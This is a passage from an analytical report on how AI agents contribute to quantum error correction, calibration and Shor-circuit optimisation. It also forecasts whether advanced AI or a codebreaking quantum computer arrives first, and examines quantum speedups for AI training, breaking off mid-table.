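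The program also handled drift. When the researchers deliberately disturbed some settings, adjusting both the controls and the decoder made the logical error rate 3.5 times more stable. However, they prepared the logical qubit again for each short run. In a long computation, the program would have to try slightly worse settings while the qubits held data the computation needed. Simulations suggest that this can work and that the method can handle tens of thousands of settings. If so, it would remove a bottleneck. By November 2026, researchers had used it to tune about 5,000 settings at once, according to *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* (2026).

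Language models now do some routine laboratory work. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Superconducting Qubit Experiments* (2026), a language model carried out a measurement using general laboratory notes and the description in a published article. In *Vibe Calibration*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to set up a new 112-qubit superconducting chip. The agent calibrated 108 qubits in 4.7 hours, and the team estimates that an expert would have needed 18 to 24 hours for the whole chip. In a direct comparison on 16 of the qubits, the agent took 0.6 hours and the expert took 3.8.

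The agent did only the single-qubit steps, and not always as finely as the expert. It didn't tune each qubit to the frequency at which magnetic noise disturbs it least, so the qubits typically kept their superpositions for 7.9 microseconds, compared with 14.4 for the expert. Checking the lines and wiring took about 1.2 of the 4.7 hours and included reconnecting cables by hand, which a faster agent would not have sped up.

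*Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that maintained a neutral-atom machine for 90 days. It completed more than 850 tasks, such as aligning laser beams and checking gates, while people gave the instructions and dealt with unusual problems. Separate software enforced safety limits on the powerful lasers, so the language model couldn't override them. The team didn't measure whether the agent saved effort or increased the number of experiments. For now, the agent's main value is probably in freeing skilled people for other work, but calibration by hand would become a bottleneck on a machine with thousands of qubits.

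### Searching for better codes

In *Multi-agent discovery of practical quantum LDPC codes*, Qian and Li (2026) used a team of AI agents to look for codes with up to 400 data qubits. Three agents proposed mathematical ideas and criticized one another's proposals. Another recorded what worked and set tasks, and the rest wrote programs that generated families of codes. An ordinary program scored each code by multiplying its number of logical qubits by the square of its distance and dividing by its number of data qubits.

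One of the new codes stores 16 logical qubits in 288 data qubits at distance 18, for a score of 18. An existing code from the same family as the gross code stores 12 logical qubits with the same number of data qubits and the same distance, for a score of 13.5. The new code stores a third more, but its checks are slightly more complicated. Qian and Li sorted codes into five classes by the complexity of their checks, and found the best code known in three classes and competitive codes in the other two.

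Researchers have tested the codes only in simulations where the checks never fail, which is much easier than real operation. A useful code also needs a fast decoder, a practical way to perform gates, and connections that engineers can build, none of which a better score guarantees.

The search for codes may matter more for neutral atoms, which can be moved to connect with distant ones. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026) lists the study behind Oratomic's 10,000-atom estimate among recent work that used AI agents to find codes. If that is right, AI has already contributed to one of the lowest estimated qubit counts, although the 10,000-atom machine would take years to break a key.

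### Shortening the circuits

The most detailed public record of AI agents improving a quantum algorithm comes from ECDSA.Fail, a competition to shorten the circuit that adds two points on Bitcoin's elliptic curve. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that more than a hundred participants and their agents made over 400 accepted submissions in about eight weeks. People generally chose the direction and judged the results, while agents wrote and tested the changes. The score, which is the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates, fell by 86%.

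This figure exaggerates the advance, because the competition started from a circuit that needed nearly four times the resources of the best published one. The most important idea also came from people. Adding points requires division, and the best circuits divide using Euclid's method for finding common divisors. Khattar and colleagues had found a way to run this method on a quantum computer with fewer resources, by recording the choices made at each step and replaying them. Schrottenloher adapted it to elliptic curves in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), which appeared days after the competition began.

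Long and colleagues found no evidence that an agent had made the same connection independently. They point out that the competition had barely started and that participants had not yet built good tools for searching the literature. Once the idea was public, agents quickly implemented it and improved on it.

A fairer comparison is with Schrottenloher's circuit, which needs 1,192 logical qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates. The best July entry, adapted to fit into the full attack, needs 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million gates. Agents and their human partners cut the gates by about 30% and the qubits by less than 3%, so an attack would finish sooner but need a machine almost as large. A later entry used only 813 qubits, 22 fewer than the circuit Luo and colleagues had published.

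Other researchers have already used one of the competition's circuits in a design that splits the attack on Bitcoin's curve into shorter runs, each of which reveals part of the key (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*). The new design uses 102 runs, each with 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates, compared with 1,457 qubits and 39.3 million gates per run in an earlier design.

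Each run is 3.87 times smaller, measured as qubits times gates, so it can tolerate a logical error rate almost four times higher. If each increase of two in code distance cuts errors tenfold, that higher tolerance saves less than one such increase. But the total work is 8.79 times that of three runs of the earlier design. The trade would mainly help someone whose machine can't run reliably for long.

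Better circuits reduce the hardware an attacker needs and take almost no resources to adopt, so they speed up progress toward a CRQC even though they don't improve the qubits. But AI agents have so far contributed much less than the twentyfold reduction between 2019 and 2025 in the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048.

### Checking Shor's algorithm in Lean

In *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (July 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used AI agents to formalize Shor's algorithm and its resource requirements in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. The agents read earlier papers, divided the argument into small steps, wrote the Lean code and repaired failed proofs. People checked that the formal statements matched the meaning of the papers.

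According to the theorem for RSA-2048, a quantum computer with 6,190 logical qubits has at least a two-thirds chance of finding a factor using 8.1 billion Toffoli gates. The team calculated the gate count by multiplying Gidney and Ekerå's 2019 estimate of 2.7 billion gates per run by three attempts, then entered the result as an assumption. The success probability is a separate input, and Lean did not derive the qubit or gate count from a circuit.

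The elliptic-curve theorem has the same limitation. It covers P-256, a standard 256-bit curve, and takes its count of 126 billion Toffoli gates from a 2017 paper. That is 1,400 times the count for one of Google's 2026 circuits for Bitcoin's curve, which is the same size. The final statement also starts with the secret number that the algorithm is supposed to find. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and plan to derive everything from a single run of the algorithm. An earlier project in Coq, another proof language, connected a factoring circuit to its success probability and gate bounds.

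The agents saved people a great deal of careful writing, but the project didn't reduce the resources Shor's algorithm needs or remove a reason to doubt it. Formal checking could be more useful for new circuits. Trail of Bits got Google's checker to accept a false claim that a circuit used no Toffoli gates. A complete proof of what a circuit computes and how many gates it uses would rule out that kind of mistake.

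### What AI cannot hurry as easily

A better design still has to be built and tested. For superconducting qubits, someone has to make the chip, mount it, connect it and cool it to within a small fraction of a degree of absolute zero. Cooling usually takes a day or more, and changing anything inside the refrigerator means warming it up and cooling it again. AI can help choose which chip to make next, but each chip still needs its own slow test.

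Materials are a particular difficulty. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of microscopic defects that disturb superconducting qubits. Physicists still debate what causes them. Better computer models might suggest a cause and a change to the manufacturing process, but engineers would then have to make enough chips to test whether the change worked and whether it could produce large chips with few broken parts.

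A quantum computer needs more wiring as it gains qubits. Each qubit on the chip that Xu and colleagues calibrated has two control lines of its own, one for microwaves and one for adjusting its frequency. A million qubits wired this way would need two million control lines, plus more for reading out results. Engineers will have to make qubits share lines or move some electronics into the refrigerator, and then test whether the extra heat and interference harm the qubits.

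Neutral-atom computers avoid most of this wiring but need many precisely aimed lasers. Guo and colleagues showed that an agent can correct a mirror that has drifted. An agent can't increase a laser's power, though, and larger arrays generally need more of it to hold and control the atoms.

Very low error rates also take a long time to measure. In Gidney's design, a logical qubit fails once in 10¹⁵ rounds, or about once every 32 years at one round per microsecond. Engineers could watch 1,600 such qubits together and expect a failure about once a week, but they would first have to build most of the machine. On neutral atoms with millisecond rounds, even a failure rate of one in ten billion rounds means waiting nearly four months for a failure. Simulations can reduce the need for such tests, but only for the kinds of error that researchers already know to include. Google's team, for example,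 discovered its hourly bursts of errors by running the hardware.

### Has AI brought the date forward?

People who build AI tools for quantum computing tend to think these tools will help practical quantum computers arrive sooner. Senior and colleagues expect neural decoders to do so, partly by making new codes usable. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AI-designed codes could shorten the wait for logical quantum computing and make calculations on logical qubits many times faster, though they call these effects speculative. Both teams work at Google, which develops AI and quantum computers. The evidence for their view is strongest in decoding and control, where AI has improved results on real chips as well as in simulations.

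Hardware is the main reason to doubt that AI will greatly speed up the building of quantum computers. Bill Coish, the physicist who reviewed the bottlenecks for the Global Risk Institute survey, judged them to be mainly engineering problems. He wasn't discussing AI, but if he is right, much of the wait will remain even if design work gets faster. Tomašev and colleagues note that a good code is only a first step, because engineers must also be able to manufacture and control the hardware it runs on.

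The decoding results allow a rough estimate of the speedup. If the number of qubits on the best machines doubles every two years, needing 40% fewer of them brings the date forward by about a year and a half. This estimate is generous because it comes from comparing Cascade with plain matching in simulation. Compared with the best ordinary decoders, the gain would be less than a year. The shorter elliptic-curve circuits add little because they hardly reduce the number of qubits needed.

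AI has therefore probably brought a CRQC forward by months so far, and perhaps by a year or two if the simulated gains carry over to large machines. The effect could grow if AI agents start making discoveries like Schrottenloher's, or if they help engineers reach a working design in fewer generations of chips. Nobody has yet measured a reduction in chip generations.

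## Which is likely to come first, and by how much?

AI that can take over AI research will probably arrive before a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC). In a simple model, the chance of this is nearly 90%, and the CRQC typically follows about 14 years later. If the AI milestone is instead a transformed economy, the two are about equally likely to come first. The gap could be much shorter if advanced AI greatly speeds up the building of quantum computers, but estimates of that effect are mostly guesswork.

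### Forecasts that compare the two directly

Few people have forecast the two arrivals together. The closest match is a play-money market on Manifold, *Which arrives first*. It compares a quantum computer that factors RSA-2048 with an AI that can write papers worthy of a top mathematics journal, unaided and for under $100,000 each. In December 2025, traders gave the AI a 74% chance of arriving first and the quantum computer 15%, with an 11% chance that neither would arrive by 2040.

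Very few people had traded in that market, and its price is now old. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum* (Grover, Haile and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 machine-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, including a computer-checked proof of a major result about the Riemann zeta function. Traders would presumably rate the AI mathematician's chances higher today.

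In November 2026, the median forecast for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus was September 2030, according to Grover and colleagues. The site's median that month for a quantum computer factoring any of the RSA challenge numbers was March 2035, four and a half years later. The gap to a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) should be longer, because it would have to factor RSA-2048, one of the harder challenge numbers.

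A few people expect quantum computing to come first. In December 2025, the Manifold market *Will the first AI Superintelligence be installed on a classical computer* gave a 13% chance that the first superintelligence would run on a quantum computer, which would have to exist first, and a 70% chance that it would run on an ordinary one.

### A simple model of the two dates

Suppose each technology has a constant yearly chance of arriving if it hasn't arrived already, and neither affects the other. Let a be the yearly rate for AI and q the rate for a CRQC. The chance that a CRQC arrives within t years is then 1 − e^(−qt). A small rate is almost the same as the chance of arrival in a single year.

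At any moment, the chance that AI is the next to arrive is in proportion to its rate, so

P(AI first) = a / (a + q)

In the latest expert survey, the range for the chance of a CRQC within ten years has a midpoint of 38.5%. Setting e^(−10q) = 0.615 gives an annual rate q of about 0.049 and a median wait of about 14 years. The more aggressive forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher imply a median wait of roughly two years, which gives an annual rate a of 0.347. At these rates, AI comes first 88% of the time.

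The two dates can fall within w years of each other in either order. If AI comes first, the CRQC has to follow within w years, which has a chance of 1 − e^(−qw). If the CRQC comes first, the same expression applies with a in place of q. Weighting each case by how often it happens gives

P(gap ≤ w) = [a(1 − e^(−qw)) + q(1 − e^(−aw))] / (a + q)

The chance that the two arrive within three years of each other is 20%, with 12 percentage points from cases where AI comes first and 8 from cases where quantum computing does. With a median of 15 years for AI's arrival, AI comes first only 49% of the time, and the chance of a gap under three years is 13%.

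The choice of AI milestone affects this calculation most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the central estimates of prediction markets and computing-power models in the 2030s, while the largest survey of AI researchers gives 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question is worded. The table keeps q at 0.049 and counts from December 2026.

| AI milestone | Median date | AI first | Gap under three years |
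|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | August 2027 | 95% | 17% |
| Superhuman AI researcher (two-year median) | late 2028 | 88% | 20% |
| General AI (Metaculus) | September 2030 | 79% | 20% |
| Economy-wide change (15-year median) | late 2041 | 49% | 13% |
| Machines better at every task (researcher survey) | 2047 | 41% | 11% |
| Full automation of labor (researcher survey) | 2116 | 14% | 4% |

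The chance that advanced AI and a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) arrive within three years of each other is never much above 20%, whatever date is assumed for AI. The probability of a CRQC's arrival is spread over several decades, so the six-year window around any AI date contains only a small part of it.

### If AI speeds up the quantum computer

The assumption that neither affects the other is probably wrong, because an AI that can do research could work on quantum hardware. If its arrival multiplied the yearly rate for a CRQC by five, the chance of a CRQC within the following three years would rise from about 14% to 52%, and the median wait would fall from 14 years to just under three.

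The multiplier doesn't change which arrives first, because it applies only once AI has arrived. But it raises the chance that the two arrive within three years of each other from 20% to 53% with the two-year AI median, and from 13% to 32% with the 15-year one. Whether they arrive close together therefore depends mainly on how much AI speeds up building quantum computers.

Five is a guess. Nobody has seen a superhuman AI researcher work on quantum hardware, and today's AI has probably brought the date forward only by months. The most explicit attempt at a number comes from Grover and colleagues, who are all affiliated with a company that sells quantum-resistant encryption. They divide the remaining work into four parts and estimate how long each would take without help from AI:

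- The number of logical qubits would reach the required level in 6.3 years.
- Real-time decoding would take 4.1 years.
- Gate accuracy and the efficiency of the error-correcting codes would take 2.7 years each.

The slowest part sets the date, which is about 2032 if AI doesn't help. If AI makes the number of logical qubits grow 1.3 times as fast, the date moves to about 2031. In the most aggressive case, AI doubles the growth rate and the date moves to about 2029. The 2032 date is optimistic because it assumes that IBM meets its published plan.

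Their model also shows why a large multiplier is hard to reach. If AI made the growth in logical qubits five times faster but did nothing for decoding, the qubits would be ready in 1.3 years and the decoder in 4.1, so the whole project would finish only about 1.5 times sooner. The researchers also acknowledge that they have the least direct evidence of help from AI on the number of qubits. Their own rule is to assume no speedup where nobody has measured one, and applying it here would leave the date at 2032.

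Manufacturing and testing that AI can't speed up also limit the multiplier. It can be at most five if they take a fifth of the remaining time, and at most two if they take half. With m = 2, the chance of a CRQC within three years of AI's arrival is 25%, and the median wait is about seven years. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) lists three areas where engineering could cause further delay: the links between parts of the machine, the cooling systems and the control electronics.

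Even people who expect very fast AI progress expect physical work to speed up much less. In the scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, AI research runs 200 times faster by February 2028, but in building robots "the bottleneck is physical," because people still have to buy and assemble equipment. Superintelligent managers in the scenario convert factories faster than anyone has before, but manufacturing speeds up by far less than 200 times.

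AI could also weaken the case for building quantum computers. Aaronson writes in *And yet quantum computing continues to progress* that they may work but matter much less than people hoped in the 1990s, partly because of advances in ordinary AI. If AI on ordinary chips solved the chemistry problems that investors want quantum computers for, some of the funding might disappear, though governments interested in codebreaking would still have a reason to pay.

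A multiplier well above two would probably require AI to keep reducing the size of the machine needed, as well as helping to build it. Grover and colleagues say the same about their earliest dates. At their model's growth rate, a design needing a tenth as many logical qubits would save about two years on that part of the work.

### How well the model holds up

Forecasters expect the yearly chance of a CRQC to change over time. In Mosca and Piani's latest survey, the midpoint estimate of the chance of a CRQC rises from 38.5% within ten years to 60.5% within fifteen. This implies an average rate of about 0.089 a year in years 11 to 15, nearly twice the rate in the first ten. The rate also rises within the first decade. The upper estimates in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) imply about 0.030 a year for the first five years and 0.053 for the next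 five. Prices on Manifold imply about 0.04 a year until 2034, 0.10 in the late 2030s and 0.07 in the early 2040s.

Assuming that quantum computing's yearly chance of arriving rises over time, instead of staying constant, makes AI more likely to come first if AI is close and less likely if it is far off. Suppose the latest survey's probability for the first decade is split in the same proportions as in the 2024 survey, with a rate of 0.089 per year after that. The chance that AI comes first then rises from 88% to 90% if the median time to AI is two years, and falls from 49% to 44% if it is 15 years.

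The constant rate for AI is also unrealistic, because it makes AI as likely to arrive in the first few months as in any later period of the same length. This matters little. AI would come first 91% of the time if it arrived after exactly two years, and 48% of the time if it arrived after exactly 15.

The value of q is more uncertain, partly because the survey predates the lower hardware estimates of early 2026. Doubling q lowers the chance that AI comes first from 88% to 78% and raises the chance of a gap under three years from 20% to 34%. Gershteyn and Alber's one-in-six chance by 2035 gives a lower q of about 0.02. With that value, AI comes first 94% of the time using the two-year median and 70% using the 15-year median, and the chance of a gap under three years is below 10% for both.

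Such forecasts also change quickly. BeInCrypto reported that the Metaculus date for factoring an RSA number had moved from 2052 to 2034. Markets on the same site can also disagree. The prices in Manifold's direct comparison fit the model if the chance of a CRQC by 2040 is about 31%, but Manifold's market on RSA-2048 implies 58%.

Secrecy is harder to model, because a government that built a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) might not announce it. The first public machine could therefore come years after the first secret one. Bernstein's even-odds date for a public machine was three years later than his date for a secret one. Of the 22 experts who commented on covert research in Mosca and Piani's survey, 27% thought it could shift the timeline by more than three years.

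Moving every quantum date three years earlier to allow for secrecy would cut the chance that AI comes first from 88% to 76%. That correction is too large, because it implies a 14% chance that a secret CRQC already exists. AI companies also keep their strongest models private at first, so a superhuman AI researcher could be in use for months before outsiders knew, which would offset part of the drop.

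### Causes that could move both dates

Market prices reveal little about how closely the two dates are linked. In October 2025, Manifold's *Will AGI, net positive nuclear fusion, and practical quantum computers be realized* gave a 30% chance that all three would arrive by the end of 2039. One commenter wondered whether that price implied a correlation, and another suggested that AI would speed up the other two. But the price is consistent with three independent events that each have a 67% chance, or with three events that each have a 30% chance and always happen together. Telling these cases apart would require a separate price for each event, under the same definitions.

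Funding is the most obvious shared cause, since a boom in technology spending could bring both dates forward and a crash could delay them. The Global Risk Institute calls investment a key variable for the quantum timeline, and some of the same companies and governments pay for both technologies. The newsletter *Recursive, Until the Power Bill* reports that the US Commerce Department is putting $1 billion from its semiconductor program into Anderon, a new factory for quantum chips, and that IBM is matching that amount.

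Shared funding affects the comparison less than one might expect. Suppose a boom that doubles both rates and a bust that halves them are equally likely. The chance that AI comes first is 88% in either case, because a/(a + q) doesn't change when both rates change by the same factor. The chance of a gap under three years is 33% in the boom and 11% in the bust, an average of 22%, just above the original 20%. Shared funding would make close arrival likely only if it largely determined both dates, but most of the uncertainty about a CRQC comes from engineering.

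A recession would probably affect AI and quantum computing unevenly. The leading AI companies have large revenues, while most quantum companies depend on investors and public money, so a long downturn could delay the CRQC more and widen the gap. In a war, governments might spend more on codebreaking and military AI, but they might also attack each other's laboratories and supply chains. In the 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, American cyberattacks slow Chinese AI research by 40%.

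Regulation is the most likely way for the order to reverse, because it could delay AI without delaying quantum computing. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a proposal from Kokotajlo's team in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Larsen, one of the planners, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the development should take perhaps a decade instead of one year. If superintelligence can't arrive before 2040, the simple model gives a 47% chance that a CRQC comes first.

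Under that plan, though, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. AI would have transformed the economy well before 2040 and could have been helping to build quantum computers for years. The CRQC might then arrive after transformative AI but before superintelligence.

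## Could a quantum computer train or run large AI models faster?

No known quantum method would speed up the training or running of large AI models at any realistic size. Quantum search offers only a quadratic speedup, and error-corrected quantum hardware is so slow that a search could have to run for years before it catches up with ordinary chips. The strongest proposal for training relies on an exponential speedup in solving linear equations, but preparing the equations and reading out the solution take more time than the speedup saves.

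### How Grover search works

Grover's algorithm finds a marked item among N possibilities when the only way to learn about an item is to check it. The quantum computer starts in an equal superposition of all the items, so each has amplitude 1/√N. It then repeats two operations. First, a checking circuit flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude. Second, another circuit reflects every amplitude about the average, so an amplitude that was 0.1 below the average ends up 0.1 above it.

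With four items, each amplitude starts at 1/2. The check changes the marked item's amplitude to −1/2, which lowers the average to 1/4. Reflecting each amplitude about 1/4 takes the three unmarked ones from 1/2 to 0 and the marked one from −1/2 to 1. A measurement gives the marked item with certainty after a single check, whereas an ordinary computer may need three.

On a longer list, each step at first adds about 2/√N to the marked amplitude, which gets close to 1 after about 0.785 × √N steps. Further steps would shrink the amplitude again, so the machine has to stop at that point. Computer scientists proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm can search an unstructured list in fundamentally fewer steps.

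Grover's algorithm gives a quadratic speedup to brute-force search, but nobody trains neural networks by brute force. A tiny model with 1,000 weights, each either 0 or 1, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, and Grover search would still take about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps to find the best one. Training instead uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reach a good setting rather than the best one. Grover's algorithm could at most help with smaller related searches, such as choosing the best of a model's many candidate answers.

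### When a quadratic speedup breaks even

Suppose an ordinary computer does Rc steps a second and a quantum computer does Rq. Searching N items takes the ordinary computer N/Rc seconds and the quantum computer √N/Rq seconds, ignoring the factor of 0.785. The times are equal when √N = Rc/Rq, and both are then Rc/Rq² seconds. Any search that takes less time than this is faster on the ordinary computer.

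| Classical steps per second | Quantum steps per second | Items at break-even | Time at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | 12 days |
| 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 10²⁴ | 32 years |
| 10¹⁵ | 100,000 | 10²⁰ | 28 hours |

The quantum speed matters most because the formula squares it. But 100,000 steps a second would be very hard to reach. The ten-microsecond reaction time in Gidney's design would leave time for only one gate per step at that speed, compared with 100 gates in sequence at 1,000 steps a second.

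*Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) derives the same break-even time and applies it to a superconducting machine that takes 170 microseconds per Toffoli gate. It assumes that a quantum step needs only 100 such gates and that an ordinary processor does the same work in 33 nanoseconds. The quantum machine then breaks even with a single processor core after 2.4 hours, and with 3,000 cores after about a year.

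They also worked through a real optimization method, simulated annealing, on a problem with 512 variables. The quantum computer would break even after 320 days against a single classical core, and after 880 years against classical computing with a thousandfold parallel speedup. Newer designs have faster gates. With one gate every ten microseconds, the 880 years would shrink to about three.

Splitting a search among many machines helps ordinary computers more than quantum ones. A thousand ordinary computers can search a list a thousand times faster than one can, but a thousand quantum computers would be only about 32 times faster than one, because the number of steps each needs depends on the square root of the length of its share.

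With a larger polynomial speedup, where the classical method takes the fourth power of the number of quantum steps, the 32 years in the table become ten seconds. Babbush and colleagues therefore advised the field to look beyond quadratic speedups.

Later studies mostly reach the same conclusion. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer compared many proposed applications in 2023. *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the comparison found a practical advantage implausible for many of them without much better algorithms. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021), a finance study, gives a less pessimistic resource estimate because it uses better circuits, but it still finds that a quadratic speedup is useful only on very large problems.

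The same arithmetic applies to using Grover search to pick the best answer from an AI model, where each check means running the model. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and uses two operations per parameter to process one word. A chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second takes 0.2 milliseconds. A quantum computer that uses one gate per operation and completes a gate every ten microseconds takes 23 days. The quantum search would have to run for more than 600 million years to break even with the chip, or about 600 years if the machine could run 1,000 gates at once. Both figures are underestimates, because a single multiplication takes many gates. Running the model once, without any search, gives no quantum speedup.

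### What the new 3-SAT algorithms change

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found classical algorithms that remove the long-run advantage of Grover's algorithm on 3-SAT, one of the best-known search problems. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions called clauses, such as "x or y or not z". Each clause involves at most three variables, but there are 2ⁿ ways to set all n variables.

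Grover search cuts 2ⁿ checks to about 2^(n/2), or 1.414ⁿ. That was already slower than the best classical algorithm, which takes about 1.307ⁿ steps because it guesses more cleverly. A quantum computer can apply Grover's idea to those guesses, which cuts the number of steps to about the square root of 1.307ⁿ, or 1.143ⁿ. Until October, this was a clear quadratic advantage over the best classical method with a proven running time.

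*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new algorithms take 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so for large enough n these classical algorithms also beat 1.143ⁿ. Many researchers had assumed that no such algorithm existed, an assumption known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A quantum computer could be faster again if someone found a way to use it to speed up the new algorithms. Grover's method doesn't do this directly, because these algorithms compute an exact sum over all the settings instead of making repeated guesses.

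The result covers clauses of any fixed length, but Grover's advantage may remain on other problems. Brunner and colleagues note that for clauses of unlimited length, it is still unknown whether a classical algorithm can substantially beat 2ⁿ. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) adds that the new methods also work on some network problems, such as finding a small set of points that touches every link. According to the paper, no such result is known for several problems in which the chosen points must also be connected.

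None of this affects a search that anyone could run. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier ones. Even after his improvements, a general 3-SAT problem would need about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, a number with about 2.6 billion digits. In an easier case with one clause per variable, the crossover is at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. OpenAI's algorithm needs even larger problems.

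At practical sizes, it is more relevant to compare quantum methods with classical programs that usually work well but come without guarantees. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that, on random problems with eight variables per clause, a quantum method combined with Grover's idea would overtake a leading classical program at 179 variables, after about 15 hours. For n variables, the quantum running time grows as 1.11ⁿ and the classical one as 1.25ⁿ, so the speedup is slightly better than quadratic.

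That machine would need roughly 74 million physical qubits, more than 70 times as many as Gidney's design for breaking RSA-2048. The growth rates also come partly from numerical experiments on small and medium problems. The compendium still treats these problems as exponentially hard for classical computers. The October algorithms disprove that for very large n, but they don't help at 179 variables.

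### The quantum linear solver

Training needs a different kind of speedup, and the main candidate comes from linear algebra. In 2009 Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd published a quantum linear solver, a quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations. Such a system is written Ax = b, where A is a known table of numbers, b is a known list and x is the unknown list.

For example, take the equations 3x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ + 3x₂ = 0. The table A stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 4 and the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 2. These directions are its eigenvectors, and the factors are its eigenvalues. The right-hand side, (1, 0), is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). Dividing each part by its eigenvalue gives 1/8 of (1, 1) plus 1/4 of (1, −1), which adds up to the solution, (3/8, −1/8).

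The quantum solver does the same thing to amplitudes. It loads b into a quantum state and uses phase estimation to label each part of the state with its eigenvalue. It then scales each part in proportion to one over its eigenvalue, a step that succeeds only some of the time, and removes the labels. In the example, the final amplitudes are in the ratio 3 to −1, so measuring gives the first position 90% of the time and the second 10%. Each measurement reveals only a position, so estimating the sizes of the numbers takes many measurements. Finding their signs takes a different kind of measurement.

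The attraction is that 30 qubits have enough amplitudes to hold the solution to a billion equations. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of equations, N, whereas standard classical methods need time proportional to at least N. Kammerlander and colleagues list the conditions for keeping this exponential advantage:

- The machine must be able to load b quickly. Loading a billion arbitrary numbers takes about a billion steps, which already cancels the advantage, so b must be mostly zeros, follow a simple rule or come from another quantum computation.
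- The table A must be sparse, meaning that each row has few nonzero entries, or have some other structure that lets a short circuit produce any entry on demand.
- The condition number must be small. For a table like the one in the example, this is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, or 2. If it grows as a power of N, the exponential advantage usually disappears.
- The user must want only a summary of x, such as an average. Reading out all N numbers takes at least about N measurements, each on a fresh run of the whole computation.

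Training a neural network fits these conditions poorly because the input is a large collection of arbitrary data and the user wants the values of all the weights.

### Turning gradient descent into linear equations

In *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed using a linear solver for training. They write many steps of gradient descent as one large system of equations and solve for all the steps together.

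In the toy model with error (w − 3)², a training step that subtracts one tenth of the slope changes w to 0.8w + 0.6. Starting from w₀ = 5, two steps can be written as three linear equations: w₀ = 5, w₁ − 0.8w₀ = 0.6 and w₂ − 0.8w₁ = 0.6. Solving them together gives w₁ = 4.6 and w₂ = 4.28, the same values as taking the steps one at a time.

Real networks are harder because their updates contain squares, cubes and products of weights. Suppose a step changes w to w − 0.1w². Carleman linearization treats w² as a separate unknown, v, so the update becomes w − 0.1v, which is linear. But v also needs an update rule, and squaring w − 0.1w² gives w² − 0.2w³ + 0.01w⁴, so w³ and w⁴ have to become unknowns too, and so on without end. Liu and colleagues cut the list off and accept a small error.

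Keeping only products of up to three weights gives about 10¹⁸ unknowns for a model with a million parameters. Covering 100 training steps raises this to about 10²⁰. An ordinary computer couldn't store that many values, but the amplitudes of 67 qubits could encode them.

Liu and colleagues prove that the running time of quantum training can grow in proportion to T times a power of log n, where n is the number of parameters and T is the number of training steps. Ordinary gradient descent takes time proportional to T times n. Their proof requires small training steps and a sparse network, in which most weights are zero. The training must also be dissipative, meaning that small errors shrink from one step to the next. This happens when the error surface curves upward in every direction, like a bowl. If a few directions curve downward, a modified method can still work, but its running time grows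 with T².

They tested these conditions by simulating training on ordinary computers. In the main test, they gave an image-recognition network with 7 million parameters some initial training, then kept only the largest 10% of its weights. Their measure of the linearization error fell at first and then grew exponentially. They therefore proposed reading out the weights every 100 steps and loading them again, which restarts the error at zero. Accuracy dropped after each readout but recovered with more training. For a second network, with 103 million parameters, they examined the shape of the error surface only once, before any further training, and found that upward-curving directions clearly dominated.

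This is some evidence for the early stage of training on small image models, but it is weaker than it looks because the error measure leaves out the many directions in which the surface is almost flat. Wolf and colleagues point out that full dissipation allows no flat directions, which is unnatural for typical networks. Liu and colleagues also assume that the update equations can be written down explicitly, which they acknowledge may not be possible for complicated networks.

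They make a good argument against the common objection that someone will find an equally fast classical method. A fast classical method for all equations of this dissipative type would let ordinary computers efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can, which few experts expect. But that argument is about the class as a whole, and the equations that come from training a real network could still be easier to solve classically.

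### The Fraunhofer estimate

In November 2026, Wolf and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich estimated how long Liu's method would take. They considered windows of 100 training steps and, in their main case, a model with only 100 nonzero weights. They made three comparisons, each including more of the work than the last.

| What the comparison includes | Model size at break-even | Time at break-even |
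|---|---|---|
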